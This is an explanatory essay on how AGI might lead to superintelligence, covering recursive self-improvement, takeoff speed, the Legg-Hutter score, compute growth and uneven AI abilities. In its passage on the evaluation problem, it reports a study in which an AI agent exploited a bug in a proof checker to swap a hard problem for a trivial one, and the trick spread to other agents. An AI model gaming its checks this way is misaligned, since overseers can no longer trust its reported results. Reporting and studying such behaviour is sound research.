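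To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers assumes that people will build human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Simulating a brain probably doesn't, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation is only a better copy of the same mind. Nobody knew in 2010 which method would work, but today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise seems more plausible now.

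In Chalmers's argument, the people who built a human-level machine could reach AI+ by improving it with the same method, without a recursive loop. Recursion becomes essential only afterwards, when a machine is more intelligent than any person who might design its successor. On his account, an AGI at the level of an average human would therefore come before superintelligence, but it wouldn't have to cause it.

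The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's conclusion requires the same assumption, and Chalmers considers it the most crucial one in the argument. He points out that it only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

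Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People may decide against building AI+, governments may forbid it, or the AI+ systems may conclude that creating successors isn't in their interest. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

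A defeater in this sense stops the process, possibly for good, without making the argument wrong. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because if each improvement were harder to find than the last, the machines would lack the ability that the argument attributes to them, and the argument would be wrong. People could have human-level AI for centuries and never get superintelligence because they chose not to build it. That possibility is a good reason to treat the two as separate stages, at least for anyone deciding what to permit.

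### Takeoff speed as a ratio

Good and Chalmers explain why a loop might start but give no formula for how fast it would run. Bostrom gives a simple one in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, he sets the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

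Bostrom doesn't define intelligence in measurable terms, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people put 100 units of effort a year into improving a human-level machine, and each point of intelligence requires 20 units. The machine gains five points a year, so a gain of 100 points takes twenty years. If AI labour raises the effort to 1,000 units a year, the same gain takes two years. If improvements also become half as hard to find, it takes one year. But if they instead become ten times as hard to find, it takes twenty years again, despite the extra effort.

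All these cases start from the same machine on the same date, but the wait for a much better one ranges from one year to twenty. A forecaster who knew when AGI would arrive still wouldn't know which case to expect. The example also simplifies Bostrom's account by holding effort constant. He expects a smarter machine to contribute more effort, so its progress would speed up unless recalcitrance also rose.

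Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

In his account, the loop takes hold some time after human-level AI arrives, at a point he calls the crossover, after which most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate the difference between weak and strong feedback. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend half a percent of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, so its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Google already has a loop, but a negligible one. If its products supported nearly everything its employees did, a 10 percent improvement in all of them might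 make the company almost 10 percent more productive, and the feedback would be obvious.

A single human-level machine would add roughly one worker to a large research project, which would leave it far short of crossover. Bostrom expects the remaining distance to be short because human-level AI would attract investment and might improve easily by running on more hardware or reading the whole internet. The guide finds his case weak, since research projects often attract more money without coming to produce most of their own inputs. A commenter on the guide also asked why developers would have left such easy gains unused until AI reached the human level. Language models support this objection, since developers trained them on much of the internet while the models were still well below people at most tasks.

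### The loop could start before AGI

Crossover requires a machine that can do AI research, and AI research uses only some human abilities. A system might design excellent learning algorithms but be very bad at teaching children or settling disputes. Chalmers notes that the loop could in principle start with a system whose overall intelligence is far below the human level, as long as it could improve itself or design better systems. He restates the argument without the word "intelligence", assuming only a "self-amplifying" capacity, one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more of it. His example is programming, since a system that programs better than people might write one that programs better still.

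Such a loop might produce better and better programmers that remained poor at everything else. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, because the explosion would spread to other abilities only if they improved along with programming. But a system that lacks an ability may still be able to build another system that has it, and he finds this indirect link between programming and other abilities more plausible. The loop would then produce AGI, and the acceleration would have begun before AGI arrived.

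Some of the most detailed forecasts of takeoff follow this order. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the milestones behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the superhuman coder milestone with an automated coder and added a stage for general expertise.

| Milestone | Definition | Range of abilities |
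|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. With 5 percent of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers | Coding |
| Automated coder | Can replace the entire coding staff of a project that is trying to build AGI | Coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researcher and can automate the field completely | All of AI research |
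| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is twice as far above the project's best researcher as that person is above its median researcher | All of AI research |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

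The original forecast measures "twice as far" on a logarithmic scale, so if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a superintelligent AI researcher's is worth sixteen times the best researcher's.

In this scheme, a researcher differs from a coder in having "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding first because code is easier to check. Running tests shows whether a program works, but finding out whether a piece of research was worthwhile may take much longer. They guess that superhuman coders would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold but AI research as a whole only about fivefold, since people would still choose the experiments and wait for them to run. That fivefold speedup would come before any machine could replace a researcher.

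TED-AI is close to what Aguirre calls full AGI. In the AI Futures Project's model, it belongs to the last phase, which begins when AI has taken over all AI research. If AGI is defined this way, it arrives during an intelligence explosion that the superhuman AI researcher has already set off. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of system Recursive AI.

The order is less certain than the list suggests. The project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. The order also depends on the definition of AGI. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires only median human ability, so AGI in that sense could easily come before the automated coder. The abilities may also arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, partly because people are bad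 at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Chalmers allows for a loop that starts below the human level, but observes that humans are the clearest example of a system able to start one.

The length of the gap depends on how much AI speeds up research, whichever machine starts the loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step would take if people did all the work with a fixed supply of hardware, and then how much AI would speed it up. Their median estimate for getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one is nineteen years of human work. They expect AI to make progress 25 times as fast at the start of this step and 250 times as fast at the end. Nineteen years of work would take about nine months at the lower speed and about four weeks at the higher one.

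The estimates of human work are mostly informed guesses. For the same step, the 80 percent range is 2.3 to 380 years. For the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, the median is 95 years and the range extends to a million years. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's newer model, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power is available.

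### Three loops and their delays

AI can improve AI through hardware as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds two feedback loops that involve hardware to the software one. It also estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each cycle | Possible gain in effective compute |
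|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a leading model, and less to refine a finished one | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips or chipmaking equipment | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, done by robots | Years to build a chip factory | About a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

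Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the order shown in the table. AI companies have direct access to their own work and can generate all the data they need to automate it. Chip research is harder to automate because the tasks are more varied, the experiments require physical equipment, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at specialised firms. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

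Because earlier loops keep running when later ones begin, Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how many loops they need. In a software explosion, better software is enough to keep progress accelerating on existing chips. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to improve the chips, but not to build the factories. A full-stack explosion requires all three loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Setting aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip technology and 90 percent with chip production as well. Adding loops makes acceleration more likely but slower to start.

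The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence could therefore be short if software improvements alone are enough, since developers could complete several cycles in a year. If progress requires new factories, one cycle takes years, at least until AI finds faster ways to build them. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of chip research and production, so a run without a sustained software explosion doesn't rule out a later explosion driven by hardware.

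The kind of loop also affects whether AGI has to come first. A system that is good only at AI research could run the software loop. A full-stack loop also includes making chips, which takes a very wide range of mental and physical skills, including some that most definitions of AGI don't require. If software alone can't sustain the acceleration, AI would probably need near-general intelligence before a full-stack explosion could begin, which is the order the usual sequence assumes.

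Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible. In the rapid scenario, software raises effective compute at least a millionfold, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips. In the bumpy scenario, software progress slows after about a thousandfold gain, and a second acceleration has to wait for chips and factories. Superintelligence by Aguirre's definition might arrive before that slowdown, and the much more demanding kind that Genewein and colleagues describe might arrive only after it. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough, and the full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. AI would be doing the research by then, but for some time nobody could tell from the speed of progress that the explosion had started.

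## The view that AGI and superintelligence are points on one scale

AI might also progress from the human level to superintelligence in the same way it reached the human level. On this view, AGI and superintelligence are two regions of one scale of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues make the most detailed case for it. They see little reason for progress to stop at the human level, since several separate obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable at that point. OpenAI had earlier described the first AGI as a point on a continuum of intelligence.

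Placing AGI and superintelligence on one scale requires a quantity to measure. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score in *From AGI to ASI*. The score is named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote the paper.

### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment is whatever responds to those actions by giving the agent observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

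Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess, so even this simple game tests learning.

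The score adds up an agent's results across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
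- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which is always between 0 and 1.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because the sum would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 for the fifth. An intelligent agent should expect 10, and the weights ensure that agents that reason this way do better on average.

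The weights depend on complexity, which is different from difficulty. An environment that behaved in very intricate ways but gave full reward for any action would be easy, yet it would have a low weight.

The next table applies the formula to a person and a machine in three environments. The numbers are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Person's reward | Machine's reward |
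|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Maze | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Board game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score | | | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Suppose the machine gets steadily better at the coin game, until its reward there is 0.9. Every gain of 0.01 adds 0.005 to its score, which rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Halfway through, it passes the person's score of 0.65, and its score keeps rising at the same rate because the formula doesn't refer to people. When the scores are equal, the machine is still worse than the person in the maze and twice as good at the board game. Two agents with the same score can therefore have very different abilities, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that the score is smooth, and they expect the abilities of actual systems to be jagged.

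### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter first described in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged across all the hypotheses. The score is a weighted total across environments, so other agents can still do better than AIXI in some of them.

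No computer can run AIXI. To weight the hypotheses exactly, a computer would need to know which programs produce the observations seen so far. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify all of them. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. For similar reasons, nobody can calculate the exact Legg-Hutter score of a person or a machine.

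Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a computable agent can still come within any chosen margin of any score an agent can have, including AIXI's. Their proof uses a program that stores a table of what AIXI would do for a certain number of steps. If the table is long enough, rewards received after it ends barely affect the score. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to fill it in.

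Some known algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. This is Genewein and colleagues' main theoretical reason for thinking that intelligence can increase gradually well beyond the human level. But the simplest of these algorithms are impractical because equal gains in intelligence require rapidly growing amounts of computing.

### Does the score have to be smooth?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of reference machine, which serves as the language. This choice matters little in many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, because a translator of fixed length can convert one language into another. But Leike and Hutter construct reference machines on which AIXI's Legg-Hutter score is close to the minimum, and others on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

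One of Leike and Hutter's reference machines puts a gap in the scale by giving 99.9 percent of the weight to an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward ever. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Leike and Hutter consider such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. Describing the task of running a company or a field of research presumably takes far more than 100 bits. If so, the tasks that would best distinguish superintelligence from AGI hardly affect the score.

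Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and they don't use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit it to tasks of present or future human interest. Their case for a continuum still holds after this change, because an average over many tasks moves gradually as a system improves, provided no single task dominates. Leike and Hutter's gap appears only because one environment has nearly all the weight. But the argument now relies on a general property of averages, so it would apply equally to scores on a long school exam.

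### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI could move up the scale after AGI. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists the same four routes and describes them as the consensus of the literature, though it cites Genewein and colleagues' report as one of its sources.

**Scaling**, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, has driven most of the recent progress in AI. Performance has often improved along predictable curves as models were scaled up. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, which would count against a smooth scale, but at least some of these jumps may come from how tests are scored. Suppose a model adds ten-digit numbers and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 95 percent, its share of fully correct answers jumps from about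 11 to 60 percent.

**New paradigms** are changes in how AI works, such as a new architecture or hardware that behaves more like biological neurons. Genewein and colleagues distinguish them from extensions of current methods, such as letting models keep learning after release. They expect some extensions to be necessary even for AGI. Paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, and developers may only look for them seriously once existing methods stop improving.

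Genewein and colleagues describe three forms of recursive improvement, each with a parallel in human evolution. AI can improve the code and chips it runs on, much as genetic evolution improved the brain. It can also produce data and tools that later systems learn from, as people do through culture. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by training on games it had played against itself. Finally, groups of AI systems can specialise and use the resources they save to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every scientific text available to him.

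**Collectives** are groups of AGIs that together achieve more than any member could, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scholar could. Some might have a central plan, and others might work like a market. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from their members' varied skills. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, but it's an open question how much they would gain from specialising.

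The recursive account of Good and Chalmers relies on the third of these routes. *From AGI to ASI* describes other routes that could lead to superintelligence even if recursion failed. If individual systems never surpassed a median person but computing power kept growing, developers could run millions of them. Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups would probably be superhuman, at least in the quantity of work they did. The routes can also reinforce each other. For example, a new paradigm that used less data would make scaling easier.

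### Ten times the computing power each year

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors:

- 1.5 for better hardware
- 2.5 for higher spending on computing
- 3 for more efficient algorithms

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Kurzweil's trend in computing power per dollar corresponds roughly to the first factor alone.

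Growth in spending is the hardest factor to sustain. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year rises almost 10,000-fold in a decade. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year.

Ten times the effective compute doesn't make a system ten times as capable. The predictable scaling curves are approximately power laws, so each further improvement requires multiplying the compute again. Suppose a model's error rate halves with every hundredfold increase. A tenfold increase would then cut errors by about 29 percent, and halving them would take two years. Other abilities may respond more or less strongly, and extra compute barely helps with some problems. Strong chess programs succeed by searching selectively, because no computer could examine every possible continuation. A tenfold gain may not even be possible on the Legg-Hutter scale, since the person in the example scored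 0.65 and no agent can score more than 1.

The extra computing directly provides more copies of a system, or faster ones, so the estimate is most informative about collectives. It also bears on the cost of automated research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They calculate that a little over a year of growth in effective compute would allow 18 times as many artificial researchers to run at the same cost. They add that the calculation should exclude growth in spending. At 4.5-fold a year, the increase would take almost two years, which is still far quicker than training people.

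### What could slow each route

Genewein and colleagues identify seven frictions, and are unsure which of them would merely slow progress and which could halt it for years.

| Friction | Routes it mainly affects | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data wall:** developers run out of good new training data | Scaling, and recursion that relies on AI-generated data | Simulations, self-play, better AI-generated data |
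| **Resources:** money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Scaling, collectives and recursion | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| **Limits of neural networks:** current methods reach a ceiling | Scaling | Extensions of current methods, new paradigms |
| **Harder research:** each new idea takes more effort to find | New paradigms and recursion | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| **Abstraction barrier:** systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Scaling and recursion | Learning from direct interaction with the world, collectives |
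| **Evaluation problem:** nobody can measure general ability above the human level | Scaling and recursion | AI-assisted tests, open-ended scientific problems |
| **Deliberate slowdown:** governments or companies hold AI back | All four | Economic and military competition |

Some routes have further difficulties. Larger collectives need more coordination, which may cancel out the gains from their size. The value of a new paradigm may become clear only after someone has paid to test it on a large scale. Recursive improvement would still have to wait for experiments and new chips.

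Most of these frictions, such as a shortage of electricity, could take effect at any level of ability. The abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem are connected to the human level in particular, so they are the most serious difficulties for the claim that this level is not special.

The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, another of the report's authors, that computation alone can't discover concepts such as force and cause. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into such concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If Lerchner is right, today's rapid gains on tests show AI mastering what people already know, and progress could slow once it has done so. Genewein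 and colleagues treat this as an open question, and point out that large groups of human-level systems might become superintelligent even if the barrier limited each system.

The evaluation problem arises because developers need to measure a system's ability to improve it. They can compare its answers with those of experts until it reaches the human level. Beyond that, they can measure its ability only in areas with an independent check, such as winning at chess. Capable systems can also find weaknesses in automated checks. In one study, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had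 no way to stop the others.

Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score, so even if it is perfectly smooth, it can't help people recognise a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept that people might not easily recognise one. Their definition is not a practical test, because applying it would require thousands of experts to work on a problem for years.

### Sharp thresholds on a smooth scale

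Gradual gains in ability can have abrupt effects. Suppose a process has ten steps, and each takes a person an hour and a machine a minute. With eight steps automated the process takes 128 minutes, with nine it takes 69, and with all ten it takes 10. Automating the ninth step makes the process less than twice as fast, but automating the tenth makes it nearly seven times as fast, though the improvement in the machine that made the tenth possible may have been no larger than the one before. Replacing the last person also lets the process run at night and lets its owner expand it without hiring anyone.

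A continuum of intelligence is compatible with the recursive account. AI research has many steps, and AI could improve smoothly until it took over the last step done by humans, after which progress could accelerate sharply. A smooth scale of ability does not settle whether this would happen, because it does not describe how fast ability grows.

Genewein and colleagues write that they mean ASI to be a "clear step change" above the median person. This is compatible with a continuum because the step comes from where they put the two labels. They set the threshold for ASI so far above AGI that hardly anyone could confuse the two, which they say spares them from defining either exactly. The distance between AGI and ASI in their report is real, but many systems could exist in between, so it isn't evidence of a natural boundary.

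They use the idea of a continuum mainly to question the expectation that AGI will transform society once, when it arrives. They think a series of transformations is more likely if AI keeps improving afterwards, because AI would lead to breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. The ten-step process suggests another reason to expect a series. The last human step is harder to automate in some processes than in others, so different industries would cross the threshold at different times, some before AGI and some long after it.

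Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before it reaches AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They think the second outcome could happen within the next decade or two. Their forecast assumes that recursive improvement does not cause an intelligence explosion, but they can't rule one out. An explosion could make the passage very rapid, so that changes that might otherwise have been spread over decades arrive almost together.

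## The view that there will be no separate human-level stage

A system's average ability can rise smoothly through the human level even if the system never matches people at everything at once. Some writers therefore expect AI to go from worse than people at some important tasks to far better at most of them, without passing through a stage that resembles a human mind. According to AISafety.info, AI will probably become vastly superhuman at some important tasks while people are still better at others. Genewein and colleagues keep AGI and superintelligence as separate labels but expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

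The case for this view draws on three claims: AI's abilities grow unevenly, software has advantages that brains lack, and all people are close together on the scale of intelligence. Each could be true without the others.

### The last skill to catch up

In this example with invented numbers, a machine has five skills, and an ordinary person scores 100 in each. Each of the machine's skills improves by its own fixed number of points a year, and some start lower and improve more slowly than others.

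| Skill | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 140 | 200 | 260 | 320 |
| Programming | 90 | 140 | 190 | 240 | 290 |
| Writing | 70 | 110 | 150 | 190 | 230 |
| Planning long projects | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Learning from experience | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Average | 60 | 98 | 136 | 174 | 212 |

In year 6 the machine is more than twice as good as a person at mathematics and programming, but still worse at learning from experience. It catches up at learning in year 8, when it is also more than twice as good at writing. Year 8 is therefore the first column in which the machine is at least human-level at all five skills, and the first in which it is at least twice as good as a person at most of them. The machine would resemble a person only if all five skills reached 100 at about the same time. That would be a coincidence, because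 the tasks that are hard for machines often differ from those that are hard for people.

This result depends on requiring AGI to cover every skill but superintelligence only most of them. Definitions of AGI usually require only most cognitive tasks. The machine matches people at three of the five skills after a year and a half and is twice as good at three of them after six and a half years, so the two stages are five years apart if each requires only most skills. Definitions of superintelligence usually require virtually all tasks, and at the same rates the machine would not be twice as good as a person at learning until year 18, ten years after it matched a person at that skill.

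The argument is more persuasive about what AGI will be like. The machine that matches people at most skills after a year and a half is better than a person at mathematics but only about a third as good at learning from experience. Calling it "human-level" would be misleading, even though it meets a common definition of AGI.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses self-driving cars to show how uneven skills could have sudden effects. A car has to be safe in all circumstances before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Cycling could then become much safer as soon as such cars were common. AI Impacts objects that people seldom have to wait until a machine can do the whole job before using its strengths. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve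 navigation. Similarly, a mathematician could use the machine in year 2 and do the planning herself. But people can't use every strength this way, since a driver who is still steering can't react as fast as a computer.

### Uneven abilities in 2026

Today's AI systems have uneven profiles of this kind. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that AI systems achieved at a high cost in computing:

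- OpenAI's systems constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.
- They also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.
- AI translated Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.
- AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

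The same report finds that current models have clear weaknesses in continual learning (acquiring new knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones), very long tasks and robust planning. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, which points to a similar weakness. No human programmer has this combination of strengths and weaknesses, since anyone who could translate half a million lines of code in two weeks would remember a good deal about the project afterwards.

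These examples are the best results of expensive runs, so they show what AI can do at its best more than how reliable it usually is. Mathematicians also need to check any manuscript without a formal proof. The successes are in areas where a computer can test much of the work, which fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's reason for expecting AI to master coding before research taste. If easy checking explains the uneven progress, the lagging skills may be the hardest to train.

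Genewein and colleagues leave open whether uneven ability is a basic property of AI or appears only because people use themselves as the standard. A person measured against a machine's abilities would look just as uneven, with excellent planning and terrible arithmetic.

### What software can do that brains can't

Even if all five skills reached the human level on the same day, the machine would have several advantages over a person because it is a program.

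As Aguirre describes, the owner of a human-level program could copy it and speed it up. Once a company has trained a program, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas a hospital has to train each surgeon separately. The owner could also have the program explore more possibilities at once, pause it, back it up or move it to better hardware. Language models can already take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet.

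Copies can also learn from one another. If they are identical, they can share and average the changes that experience has made to their neural networks. People have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to reconstruct it. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that a recording of somebody else's decisions may not contain enough information to teach a system how to decide.

These advantages grow as computers improve, while the brain stays about the same. A program that thought as well as a person would therefore be far more productive, perhaps from its first day. But speed and memory mostly increase the quantity of work, and thinking a thousand times as fast would not help a program that could never find the right idea.

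Biological brains may have advantages of their own, and could in principle use less energy than digital computers. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people also benefit from communicating slowly, because they can exchange so little of the information they can process that they have to form deep models of the world and of one another. A machine that takes in data quickly might never need such models. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to give machines some of these models, though perhaps not enough.

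### From a thousand copies to a hundred million

The number of copies could grow very quickly. The table starts with 1,000 copies of a human-level system and applies three yearly growth rates. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, so a flat budget would run at least four times as many copies each year. They estimate that effective compute will grow tenfold a year when growth in spending is included. They also cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who estimate that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year.

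| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 4,000 | 64,000 | About 1 million |
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 25-fold | 25,000 | About 16 million | About 10 billion |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year for a decade, it will increase by a factor of 10 billion, and for every copy developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people. Even at fourfold a year, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen faster than that, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though price competition explains part of the drop.

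These figures are for copies of the same system, but developers might prefer a better system that needs much more computing per copy, or use the extra computing for research. Every figure in the table would also be a hundred times smaller if the first AGI were so expensive that its developer could run only ten copies.

Whether 100 million human-level copies amount to a superintelligence depends on how well they can divide the work. Suppose a project would take one worker ten years. Nine years of the work can be split into independent parts, and the last year consists of steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies would finish the nine years' worth in about three days, and the whole project in about a year and three days. Using 100 million copies would save only about three days more.

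Faster thinking can shorten sequential steps, which adding more copies can't. If each copy thinks ten times as fast, a year of sequential steps takes a little over five weeks, provided all of it is thinking. If half of that year is spent waiting for cells to grow or machines to wear out, the project takes more than six months no matter how fast the copies think. Genewein and colleagues note that some experiments have to run in real time because nobody can simulate living organisms or economies accurately enough.

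Coordination also takes up some of the group's time. If every member talks to every other, a group of ten has 45 pairs in contact and a group of 1,000 has almost 500,000. Human organisations reduce this burden with layers of managers, who pass on only part of what they know. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might need fewer layers because it could in effect talk to every employee.

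The copies would also need different skills. The team's owner could train one copy as a chemist and another as an engineer, then duplicate each as needed, which weakens the objection that many median workers can't replace experts. This works only if the system can reach expert level in those fields.

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first AGI, would count as superintelligence. That seems right for work that can be divided among many copies, such as searching software for security flaws. It is less clear for work that depends on a single difficult insight, which matters because their definition of superintelligence requires superiority on virtually all tasks.

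AI Impacts argues that copying alone is unlikely to make the change sudden either, though it might amplify a sudden advance. Nearly all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, yet a new audio player can spread to millions of computers without transforming anything, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. By the same reasoning, if AI improves gradually, the first human-level copies will replace millions of copies that were nearly as good.

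### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they are used to comparing humans with one another. They picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point, since their brains are nearly identical, and intelligence far above Einstein's may be possible. An AI that improved steadily along this scale would seem stupid for years and then pass from village idiot to genius in a short time.

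The related hominid-variation argument is based on evolution. Humans are far more successful in many ways than their closest relatives, though the evolutionary distance between them is small, so a fairly small change in the brain seems to have brought an enormous gain. If AI research follows a similar pattern, a modest improvement near the human level could also have very large effects.

AI Impacts objects that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, and that the ability to do physics or build cities was a side effect. An engineer who aimed for those abilities directly might have been able to build a chimpanzee-sized brain that was only somewhat worse at them than a human one. It adds that humans may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group keep and share what its members discover. Language models already learn from that shared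 store, so they can't repeat the gain that humans got from creating it.

In a variant of the argument, the difference is due mainly to brain size, which suggests that more hardware would bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they reached human level. Developers' spending on computing in recent years supports this.

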